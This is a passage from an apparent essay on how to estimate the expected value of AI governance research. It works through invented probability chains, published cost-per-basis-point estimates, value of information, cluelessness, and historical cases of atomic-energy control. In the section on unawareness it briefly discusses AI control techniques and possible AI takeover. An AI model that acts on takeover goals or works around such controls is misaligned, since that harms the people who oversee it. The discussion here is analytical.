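where p is the probability of short timelines, d is how much the precaution reduces the chance of a catastrophe in that case, and H is the harm a catastrophe would do. Suppose p is 0.25 and the harm is a thousand times the cost of the precaution. It still has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who point only to the size of H leave out d, which may be tiny. It could even be negative if, for example, a hasty rule kept better defences off the market.

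Sarma and colleagues recommend robust investments that avoid this choice. For dangerous capabilities, however, they think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building the means to evaluate AI too early. For jobs, they would let governments respond to measurable effects such as layoffs and falling wages. But governments would still have to prepare retraining and benefit systems years in advance, and a very sudden loss of jobs could overwhelm those systems.

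The case for early evaluation is convincing because evaluators are fairly cheap, but it doesn't justify an expensive licensing system today. A researcher can still draft one assuming that AI will arrive soon, because a draft places very little burden on the public until a government adopts it. She should state what evidence would justify adopting it, such as tests showing that a model can help people design dangerous pathogens. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a model is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet.

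## How to estimate the expected value of a research project

The leverage figures in the previous section were invented. To estimate leverage for a real project, a researcher has to put a number on each step of her theory of impact. People who study agricultural research have tried this for decades, since much of that research is also meant to change government policy. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, asked for assessments that covered every step, from the cost of the research through its influence on policymakers to the effects of the policy. In *Policy for plenty*, Norton and Alwang (1998) expected such assessments to need subjective estimates and some measure of the uncertainty in those estimates. Assessments of AI governance research depend even more on subjective estimates, because most of the relevant decisions haven't been made yet.

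### A chain of five numbers

The researcher with the imagined chip-smuggling study could start with these five questions. The answers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will a government have to decide whether to close the loophole? | 0.3 |
| If so, will the study reach the official who decides? | 0.2 |
| If it does, will it change the decision for the better? | 0.05 |
| What share of that improvement would nobody else have supplied? | 0.5 |
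| How much would the better decision lower the risk of catastrophe? | 1 percentage point |

Multiplying them gives the expected reduction in risk:

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000015

That is about 1 in 67,000. Each answer assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the 0.05 is the chance of changing the mind of an official who has already read the study. The fourth number makes this an estimate of counterfactual impact. If another group would have published the same finding two months later, the study's impact is only the value of having the finding two months earlier.

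The last number needs the most care. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* distinguishes relative from absolute reductions in risk. A relative reduction of 10 per cent lowers a risk of 80 per cent to 72 per cent, but a risk of 20 per cent only to 18 per cent. The table uses an absolute reduction, such as one percentage point, from 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

The one-percentage-point reduction in risk is an average, so it also has to account for the chance that later steps in her theory of impact fail. If closing the loophole has only a one in ten chance of leading to longer safety tests at American companies, those tests would have to lower the risk by 10 percentage points for the average to be one. Very few single rules are likely to lower it that much, so the example probably overstates the study's expected value.

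### Subtracting the harm

The study could also lead the official to a worse decision. She might write a rule so broad that it cuts off allied companies, or one that pushes Beijing to spend more on its own chips. Suppose there is a 0.02 chance of this, and a worse decision would do as much harm as a better one would do good. The expected reduction is then

0.3 × 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.02) × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000009

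If the chance of a worse decision is 0.05, the study's expected value is zero. If a worse decision would do three times as much damage as a better one would do good, even a 0.02 chance of a worse decision makes the expected value negative, at −0.000003. Small errors matter because the result depends on the difference between two small numbers. If the damage and the good are equal in size, raising the chance of a worse decision from 0.02 to 0.03 would cut the value by a third.

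Some harms can occur without any official acting on the research. For example, a smuggler could learn a new route from the published study. If there were a 1 per cent chance that this raised the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would be 0.00001, slightly more than the study's remaining expected benefit. This harm depends on only one uncertain step, while the benefit depends on four. The researcher could avoid most of the harm by giving the details to officials privately.

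The harm branch may be larger for people who work closer to decisions. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that jobs there carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers, and that it can be hard to know whether a policy you helped enact did any good. Some critics doubt that anyone can give meaningful numbers for either branch.

### What people have published

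Few people have published estimates like this for AI policy. One of the most detailed is *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025), which estimates the value of donating to the congressional campaign of a New York state legislator who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

Neyman estimated that an extra $300,000 would win about 1,000 votes, and that these votes had a 1.6 per cent chance of deciding the election. That is about $190,000 per percentage point added to the chance of winning. He then cut the estimated benefit by 10 per cent because opponents might raise more money in response, and doubled it because early donations attract endorsements and other donors. These adjustments lowered the cost to about $105,000 per percentage point, or $85,000 for donations on the first day of the campaign.

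He also guessed that a win would lower existential risk by about 1 in 5,000. He said this depended on his particular views on AI, including that a member of Congress who made AI safety a priority could plausibly get $1 billion for it into a federal budget. If raising the chance of a win by one percentage point costs $85,000, then lowering existential risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) costs about $4.25 million.

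Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, redid the first half of this estimate using ranges instead of single numbers. Neyman had given even odds that a percentage point truly cost between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens got a range of $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of winning one vote, and he thought another five to ten hours of research could allow a more confident estimate.

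He also pointed out that the model stops at the election. Nobody had modelled how a representative affects legislation, or how that legislation affects the risk of extinction. The 1 in 5,000 is therefore much less well supported than the $85,000, although an error in either matters equally.

Neyman's comparison with other uses of the money is more relevant to research. His "admittedly wild guess" was that $500,000 to $1 million could create one career in AI governance that wouldn't otherwise have happened. He thought ten such careers would probably be substantially worse than having Bores in Congress, though maybe by less than a factor of ten. If so, each career would lower existential risk by between 2 and 20 in a million. The estimate for the smuggling study, 9 in a million, falls inside that range, which suggests that its invented inputs are rather optimistic, since it is a single study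 and not a whole career.

Another estimate covers the whole AI safety community. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published in 2026 but written some years earlier, assumes that the community has between 300 and 10,000 members and has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 per cent. With guesses for pay and career length, this gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

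Published numbers can also be wrong. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes another model's default values as a 0.6 per cent reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the reduction is absolute, it is 60 basis points, and the cost should be about $133 million to $333 million per basis point. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* includes a figure whose source its author later couldn't identify, and the author warned that other figures in the post were probably wrong too. Anyone who borrows such an estimate should redo the arithmetic and replace the inputs they don't believe.

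### What a reduction is worth and what to pay for it

A funder still has to compare the reduction in risk with its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a standard value of life, under which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the smuggling study's risk reduction of 0.000009 would be worth $90 a person, or $27 billion to a country of 300 million people.

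At Neyman's price, though, the same reduction costs about $380,000. A funder who can get it for that price shouldn't pay a billion dollars just because it is worth more. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses headphones as an example. Its author would pay $6,000 for a good pair if there were no other way to get them, but excellent ones cost less than $500.

The two figures apply to different decisions. Jones estimates how much society should spend in total, and finds that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. A funder choosing between two studies needs to know which one lowers the risk more per dollar.

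### How the uncertainty multiplies

Neyman's range for the cost of a percentage point roughly matches an estimate with a one-standard-deviation factor of 3. This means the true value has about a two in three chance of lying between a third of the middle estimate and three times it.

Suppose each of the four probabilities in the chain is this uncertain, their errors are independent, and each has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve). The errors partly cancel, because a guess that is too high in one place may be too low in another. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 9, where four errors in the same direction would give 3⁴, or 81:

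standard deviation of the logarithm: σ = √4 × ln 3 ≈ 2.2

one-standard-deviation factor: e^σ = 9

mean ÷ median: e^(σ²/2) ≈ 11

The mean is about 11 times the median because the product can't fall below zero but is occasionally very large. Half of the mean comes from the top 1.4 per cent of cases.

This is only an approximation, because a probability can't exceed one, so the 0.5 in the example can't triple. If every factor is capped at one, the mean is only about four times the product of the researcher's middle estimates.

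She can avoid this problem by using averages from the start. When the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the product. If her 0.2 is an average over everything she thinks might happen, it needs no correction. If it is her most typical case, the result will probably be too low. But she shouldn't just multiply it by 11, because most of the added value would come from rare cases in which everything goes unusually well, and she probably knows least about those.

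The choice of units also matters. In the estimate for the AI safety community, the median cost is about $27 million per basis point of risk reduction, but the mean is about $94 billion because a few cases with almost no benefit inflate the average. If the same model is expressed as risk reduction per dollar, the mean corresponds to about $7.4 million per basis point. A funder who wants to know how much good to expect from a fixed budget needs this last figure.

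As with the steps towards a treaty, the factors may not be independent. A decision that is likely to arise also tends to attract other researchers. Suppose the loophole is equally likely to become a prominent issue or an obscure one. If it is prominent, the chance of a decision is 0.5, but the share that only this researcher would supply is 0.2. If it is obscure, the figures are 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.5, as in the original chain, and their product is 0.15. But the true average is

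(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.09

so the simple calculation makes the study look two thirds more valuable than it is.

Rethink Priorities ran into several of these problems in 2023, when it built a computer model for comparing charitable projects. The model draws 150,000 random combinations of inputs, and projects fail or backfire in some of them. For projects meant to reduce existential risk over a very long future, the average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. It took billions of draws to get a stable average.

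The model also treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. In a comment on Shiller's overview of the model, one of the people who worked on it said users should take all of the default assumptions lightly. A model like this is most useful for finding which input matters most.

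### Learning before choosing

Much governance research is meant to help people judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. IDinsight's *Valuing New Information* (2022) describes how to quantify the benefit of such research so that a funder can compare it with the cost. The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve because the person making it learned something first.

Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies for American chip makers shows where this could help. Suppose such a goal would be worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is harmful, and a funder thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that it is good. Pursuing it without further research is worth

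0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1

Now suppose a study would give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, whether the goal is good or bad, and the funder would pursue the goal only if the study supports it. The value becomes

0.55 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.45 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.5

The study is therefore worth 1.5. Even a perfect study would raise the value to only 5.5, so no study of this goal can be worth more than 4.5.

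This calculation also includes the chance that the study does harm. The study has a 31.5 per cent chance of correctly stopping a harmful goal and a 16.5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a good one. The difference is 15 percentage points, and multiplying it by 10 gives the same 1.5.

A study is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the funder were already 90 per cent sure that the goal was good, an unfavourable result would only lower her confidence to about 79 per cent, and she would still go ahead. If she is 55 per cent sure, as in the original example, the study is useful only if it is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Research is most valuable when people are close to undecided, a lot depends on the choice, and the study is accurate enough to settle it.

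Someone must also act on the result. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the funder reads the study and follows it, its value falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Itad's *Value of Evaluation* (2016), a discussion paper about the British aid department, argues that an evaluation's value is closely linked to its use, so people should know what they will use it for before they pay for it. Delay can also cancel the benefit. If the goal loses more than 60 per cent of its value while the funder waits for the study, the funder would have done better to go ahead without it.

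### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A funder with a hundred possible topics can't build a chain for every project. A common shortcut is to ask how much it would matter to solve a problem (scale), how much of it extra work would solve (tractability), and how few resources it already gets (neglectedness). If these are defined carefully, they multiply to give the value of an extra dollar:

value per dollar = (value ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase ÷ dollar)

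Here is an invented example for a grant of $1 million.

| | Chip monitoring | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction if fully solved | 1 percentage point | 0.5 percentage points |
| Share solved by 1 per cent more resources | 0.1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Current spending | $20 million | $2 million |
| Increase from the grant | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Risk reduction from the grant | 0.005 percentage points | 0.0125 percentage points |

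Whistleblower protection has half the scale and half the tractability of the other topic, but it gets a tenth of the money, so the grant does two and a half times as much good there (0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5).

Dickens relies heavily on neglectedness in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*. He looks at policy advocacy before policy research partly because, by an estimate based on LinkedIn data, AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. He also makes what he calls an extremely basic case for working on how AI will affect animals. He supposes a 20 per cent chance that AI that serves humans well will be bad for animals. Work on this gets much less than 20 per cent as much funding as AI safety, so he infers that extra money may do more good there than in AI safety.

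That inference holds only if tractability is about the same in both fields. But a topic may be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up. In that case, the funder has to lower the estimate of tractability, so a small budget counts against the topic as well as for it. The ratio of researchers to advocates is similarly weak evidence, because nobody knows what the right ratio would be.

The shortcut also assumes steadily diminishing returns. If a team needs a minimum size, as in one version of the ten researchers example, the first million spent on a neglected topic may do less good than the tenth. Funding for a topic can also change quickly when a large funder such as Coefficient Giving expands, so an estimate of neglectedness may soon be out of date.

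It can also be hard to decide which resources count. Companies spend money on AI policy, but Dickens thinks most of that money goes to opposing safety rules. Including it in the total would make the topic look crowded, when this opposition makes allies more valuable. The shortcut also has no harm branch, since it treats all extra work as progress towards a solution. The shortcut is a reasonable way to choose ten topics out of a hundred, but a funder should build a chain before choosing a project within those topics.

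### Counting an asset that serves several decisions

The chain so far links one study to one decision. The study's other assets, such as the researcher's reputation and contacts, could also help with decisions unrelated to smuggling. Leaving out these benefits makes the estimate too low, but they are easy to count twice.

The safest method is to list the decisions first and the assets second. For each decision, the researcher compares how well it would go with everything the project leaves behind and without the project. Suppose she estimates that the study has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the official, partly because the official trusts her. If she then adds her reputation as a separate benefit for the same decision, she counts that trust twice. For the same reason, she can't multiply her answer by five to reflect Dafoe's guess that about 80 per cent of the value lies outside the written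 product.

A person also has limited time. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that only a decision about export controls arises, a 0.2 chance that only one about inspecting data centres does, and a 0.1 chance that both come up in the same month. Her advice would be worth 6 units for export controls and 4 for inspections. Adding the two decisions separately gives

0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.6

But if she can only advise on one of them when they coincide, she would choose export controls, and the total is

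0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.2

A written report could serve both decisions at once, and for a report 3.6 would be correct.

The benefits may also overlap. If each of two decisions would independently halve the risk, together they would remove three quarters of it. The overlap hardly matters for reductions as small as the ones in this section, but it matters when someone adds up the effects of a whole field.

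Several people may also claim the same success. Suppose a rule passes only because a researcher found a loophole and an advocate took the finding to Congress. The rule would not have passed without either one, so each has a counterfactual impact of one whole rule, and a funder who paid both and added these up would report two rules. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here, the second person to join adds the whole rule, and each person is second in half of the orders, so each gets credit for half. As a rough version, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people needed.

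Sometimes the credit can't be divided even after the event. ACIAR, an Australian agency that funds agricultural research abroad, published a study of how to assess policy research when there is little or no evidence that anyone used it, or when nobody can tell which work caused the change. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more project can partly avoid this problem. If the advocate will keep working whether or not the project is funded, the funder can estimate how much value the researcher would add and credit all of it to her project. If the funder is paying for both, it should estimate their combined value and compare it with their combined cost.

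## When nobody can tell whether the work helps or harms

The researcher had to estimate the smuggling study's expected good and expected harm before she could subtract one from the other, and she may not be able to defend either estimate. If her study leads officials to enforce the export controls more tightly, that might slow a dangerous rival and leave more time for safety tests, as she hopes. But Beijing might conclude that Washington wants to hold China back and so refuse to discuss a treaty, and American companies might use their longer lead to race further ahead.

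Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. A researcher who doubts only how much good her study would do can still publish it, but if she doubts whether it would do more good than harm, she doesn't know whether to publish it at all.

Even in hindsight, it is unclear whether some past work on AI safety and governance did more good than harm, and people disagree about why. Some think the field lacks the right concepts and that better theory would settle the question. Others think politics is inherently chaotic, and that you would have to simulate many societies like ours to find out what a piece of work changed. A system that looks chaotic may just be poorly understood. The planets, for example, seemed to wander arbitrarily until Kepler worked out the laws of their motion. But some systems really are chaotic, and nobody knows how far this is true of AI politics.

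### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, separates two problems. In the simple one, an act has countless effects that nobody could foresee. If you help an old woman across the road, you slightly delay other people, and some couple conceives a different child as a result. Everything that child does is then a consequence of your act.

Greaves accepts that unforeseeable effects won't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero (√10,000). But you have no more reason to expect a future dictator if you help the woman than if you walk past. So the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, and you can decide by the ones you can foresee.

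Complex cluelessness arises when you have reasons to think one option would tend to have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population. Export controls are another example. They might slow a rival, depending on how much compute its companies need, but they might also lead to a race, depending on how leaders react to pressure. Because these effects depend on different things, there is no reason to assume that they balance.

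A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children have strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most manage to choose.

### An effect between −2 and +3

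In this invented example, publishing the study is worth +5 if tighter controls mainly slow a dangerous rival and −5 if they mainly intensify the race. Not publishing is worth 0. If p is the probability that they mainly slow the rival, then

EV(publish) = 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

Someone who puts p at 0.6 gets an expected value of +1 and publishes. But suppose the researcher thinks the evidence doesn't support any single number and she could defend anything from 0.3 to 0.8, which philosophers call having imprecise probabilities. The expected value then ranges from −2 to +3. She can no longer simply pick the option with the highest expected value, and the rules philosophers have proposed instead give different answers.

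| Rule | What it says here |
|---|---|
| Maximality: an option is permissible unless another is better at every probability in the range | She may publish or not |
| Restrictive: an option is permissible only if no other is better at any probability in the range | Both options are wrong |
| Supervaluational: a verdict is definite only if it holds at every probability in the range | No definite verdict |
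| Worst case: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Don't publish (0 beats −2) |
| Midpoint: treat p as 0.55 | Publish (+0.5) |

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that maximality has faults but is too plausible to rule out. He applies it to a choice between the mosquito nets and a charity that grants sick children's wishes at about $7,500 each. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could matter more than either charity's direct benefits, and nobody knows which donation would raise or lower that risk. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about the total good may therefore choose either charity. Mogensen expects that spreading awareness of the dangers of AI won't be obligatory either, because there is so little evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims.

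He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. Even so, he doesn't ask donors to stop comparing charities.

Adding a small, certain benefit to one option doesn't settle the choice. If writing the study also trains a newcomer, which is worth +1 whatever happens, the range becomes −1 to +4 and maximality still permits both options. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra +1 would have made writing the study the better one.

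In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) rejects imprecise probabilities, arguing that perfectly rational people always have exact ones. One of his examples uses two bets and also works with the researcher's numbers. The first bet wins $15 if controls slow the rival and loses $10 if they don't, and the second does the reverse. Across her range, the first is worth between −$2.50 and +$10, and the second between −$5 and +$7.50. Under maximality, she may turn down each bet, although taking both would earn her $5 for certain.

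Even funders who keep their imprecise probabilities can benefit from evaluating projects together. Suppose a second project, on how to reassure Beijing, is worth +7 if controls intensify the race but −3 if they work, because reassurance eases the pressure. Its expected value ranges from −1 to +4, which also includes zero. But the two projects together are worth +2 in either case, which a funder who judges each one separately could miss.

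### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In these examples the researcher at least knows what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that in practice our list of possibilities is vague and incomplete. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI leaves humans a hundredth of the reachable universe and others in which it turns everything into paperclips. Other possibilities haven't occurred to anyone. The ones we think of may also be a biased sample, since people keen to act may find it easier to think of ways their project could help.

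DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, techniques for preventing an AI from doing damage even if it has harmful goals. He guesses that work on AI control could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1 percentage point, because the work might make companies complacent or speed up AI development. He admits he made these numbers up, and says nothing justifies a narrower range. But a made-up range isn't evidence that AI control might be harmful. To show that, he would need evidence that complacency could plausibly outweigh the direct benefit.

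A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

- To prefer an action for its total consequences, you need grounds to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
- If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no such grounds.
- Our understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that vague.

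So nobody can justify preferring one action to another by its total consequences. DiGiovanni points out that other reasons remain, such as honesty and compassion. The researcher might publish because citizens are entitled to know how well a law works.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that we could find out indirectly what a better-informed judge would say, much as patients follow a doctor's advice without understanding the treatment. But a doctor has treated other patients, and nobody has a comparable record of steering the long-run future.

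The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people face gaps like these in ordinary decisions without being clueless. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary decisions rarely depend on arbitrary guesses about the missing details, while judgements about the good of the whole cosmos do. This suggests that a researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a narrower goal. If she wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years, she doesn't have to compare human and alien civilisations. She still has to judge how the Chinese government would react, but she can look for evidence about that. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live can't narrow the goal so easily, because a project that lowers the risk for twenty years might still make the distant future worse.

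### When competition pushes back

A project can also have the right aim and still change nothing. Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society in ways that people can do little about. An old reply to determinists is that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

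He therefore doesn't think of history as the sum of everyone's efforts. The system may partly offset an effort's effect, cancel it or reverse it. For example, the German and Japanese economies were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade.

The strength of the pushback determines how much of an effort survives:

net effect = effort × (1 − share undone)

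If Chinese factories replaced 80 per cent of the chips that tighter controls cut off, a fifth of the controls' effect would remain. If the controls led those factories to add more chips than China had lost, the controls would backfire. A company that delays a model on its own has a similar problem, since its customers may move to a rival that didn't wait.

Dafoe's view is disputed. Older writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a force with its own will. Later, social constructivists studied how people had made decisions about technology and found dead ends and competing visions. Even the shape of the bicycle wasn't settled in advance. Critics in this tradition object that talk of inevitable AI discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of what is possible, and should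 put their energy where it will have a lasting effect.

He gives examples of choices that last. Once a city has spread out around the car, it is hard to build a dense centre for pedestrians. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. But he thinks people often exaggerate how far early choices lock in a technology. In AI, a way to verify a chip's location might last if manufacturers build it into every chip. An enforced rule that binds all competitors is also more likely to last than one company's promise, because nobody gains an advantage by breaking it.

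The post-war recoveries also show the limits of determinism. West Germany and Japan regained economic growth under governments very different from the ones that had started the war. Similarly, competition may largely determine whether advanced AI arrives without determining who controls it or how safe it is, and governance researchers mainly work on those last two questions.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

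Greaves's argument supports ignoring accidental effects, such as the study making an official late for a train, because the unknown good and bad ones cancel out in expectation. This is a common reply to sign uncertainty, but it doesn't work for Beijing's reaction, because the researcher has specific reasons to expect one.

DiGiovanni rejects the reply even for possibilities nobody has thought of. He argues that each time we discover a new way for a project to backfire, we should also revise our view of what else we might be missing, and that these revisions are unlikely to balance exactly. It may still be reasonable to assume an even balance until evidence points one way. For example, if most of the surprises in earlier work on export controls were bad, the researcher should expect more bad ones.

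### Doing nothing is also a choice

If the researcher doesn't publish, officials will still decide about the loophole, but they will know less about it. The worst-case rule seemed to favour not publishing only because the example gave silence a value of exactly zero. Suppose instead that an unchecked rival would do 10 units of harm. Not publishing is then worth −10 if the controls would have slowed the rival and 0 if they would have intensified the race. Publishing adds 5 to the first figure and subtracts 5 from the second, so it is worth −5 either way. Across her range of probabilities, not publishing is worth between −3 and −8. Its worst case of −8 is lower than −5, so the rule now favours publishing, although publishing could still be anywhere from 2 units worse to 3 units better than not publishing.

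This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as the safe default. It doesn't refute DiGiovanni, who accepts that we always have to choose something but replies that having to choose gives us no reason to pick one option over the other.

### Can research narrow the range?

Further research could help the researcher decide if it moves the whole range for p to one side of the break-even point. If she learns enough to put p between 0.55 and 0.75, publishing has an expected value between +0.5 and +2.5 and is the better choice under every rule in the table. But if she narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, she knows much more than before and still can't tell whether the study would help.

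She should therefore look for facts that could take her past 0.5. She could find out how quickly Chinese chip makers are improving and whether Chinese officials changed their plans after earlier controls. She probably can't find out how two leaders will behave in a crisis that hasn't happened. Research may also turn up a new danger and widen the range, or bring little clarity, as Muehlhauser found with work on strategy. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that changed their overall view, to see which methods still work.

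### Does capacity escape the problem?

Building capacity by training experts lets a field put off deciding whether export controls are good until those experts know more. It doesn't fully avoid the dilemma, because skilled and credible people can also do more damage when they are wrong. Dafoe makes a similar point in the interview, saying that well-intentioned leaders can still bring about a bad outcome if they are clumsy.

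Suppose a programme trains ten people, each of whom later improves an outcome by one unit if right and worsens it by one unit if wrong. If they are right with probability r, the programme is worth

10 × (2r − 1)

This comes to +2 if r is 0.6 and −1 if r is 0.45. A funder who can't say where r lies between those figures can't tell whether training helps or harms, just as the researcher can't tell whether her study does. If all ten learned from the same teachers, they may also make the same mistake at the same time.

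We have some reason to expect r to be above one half. People who decide about export controls in 2030 will know whether China has learned to make good chips. They will also have more practice, though practice in winning arguments may not improve their judgement. Money spent on persuasion gives people more influence whether they are right or wrong, while training in forecasting or in evaluating AI systems should make them right more often. The capacity built by such training is therefore more likely to be robust.

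The programme's value also depends on whether the experts know when to stay out of a decision. Suppose the evidence is clear in half of the decisions, where they are right 80 per cent of the time, and unclear in the rest, where they are right only 40 per cent of the time. The programme is worth +2 if they push for something every time and +3 if they stay out of the unclear cases. But an adviser who has spent ten years earning a minister's trust may find it hard to say that she doesn't know.

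## Whether research written in advance has shaped later decisions

The chance that an official reads a study and changes a decision because of it has so far been an invented number. The true figure can't be found in history, but people have sometimes written about a powerful technology before governments or companies had to act on it. Three such cases can be used to test the product model, the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers: the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, American and European rules on chips and computing power since 2022, and AI companies' safety policies since 2023. For each case, the questions are what people wrote, who used it, what changed, and what would probably have happened anyway.

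### Two ways of using research

The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished between instrumental use of research, in which officials apply it directly to a decision, and conceptual use, in which it changes how they think about a problem or its possible solutions. The smuggling study has an instrumental use if an official reads it and closes the loophole. It has a conceptual use if, after ten years of such studies, officials take for granted that they can influence AI through chips, even if none of them remembers who wrote them.

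Weiss thought that research very rarely influences a decision directly. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) largely agrees, because research is one input among many, different studies reach different conclusions, and officials more often use a study to defend an opinion than to form one. One exception is the US census, whose results determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. In fiscal 2011, federal programmes that had to show evidence of their effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion in non-military discretionary spending, or less than 0.2 per cent. That figure probably understates the influence of research, because it excludes programmes that used evidence without being required to.

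Conaway, who has spent her career trying to connect research and policy, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. Weiss didn't consider conceptual use an ideal, because ideas that spread slowly through a government are often oversimplified or wrong by the time they reach decision-makers. She warned that the result could be "endarkenment".

Conceptual influence is also very hard to disprove. As the National Research Council points out, officials probably can't say exactly how they use what they know. An author whose paper changed no decision can still claim that it changed how people think about the issue. A claim of influence is therefore more credible if somebody can name a person who used the work, or find a distinctive part of it in a later text.

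### A novel and a patent

The atomic case begins with H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, in which a war fought with atomic bombs destroys the world's major cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932 and regarded it as fiction. The following year, in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. Szilard then realized that an element that releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

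Dafoe uses this as an example of helpful foresight. In his reading, Wells helped Szilard foresee that avoiding an arms race would require global control of atomic weapons. Szilard's recollections support only part of this. The novel did alert him to the danger of atomic bombs, but he found its ending, in which the survivors set up a world government, rather utopian.

Wells influenced Szilard's thinking, but it is hard to say whether this did any good. Szilard had given up on the chain reaction by the end of 1938, when German chemists split the uranium atom and revived the idea. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how he pressed the US government to start a bomb programme in 1939. He therefore helped to bring about the weapon that Wells had warned of. Somebody would probably have built it anyway, since scientists around the world knew by the start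 of the Second World War that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had programmes at some point.

### Good advice that had little effect

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944 he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged that the United States tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and begin talks on international control. His memorandum to Roosevelt correctly predicted an arms race but gave no details of how control would work.

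Bohr's proposal failed. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his meeting with Roosevelt mainly led the president to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr left thinking he had impressed him. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

Advice from inside the government could also go unheeded. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the most senior American science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American one. Yet when American officials developed their policy on international control, they generally believed that a Soviet bomb was many years away. They relied heavily on General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore.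 Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging him effectively, and the public trusted Groves because he was the person most likely to know the secrets.

In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to set the limit of what anyone could say in public. He assumed the report would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it proved especially helpful to the Soviet bomb project. This may be the clearest instrumental use of any document in the episode, and it was the opposite of what the publishers wanted.

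### A plan that became policy

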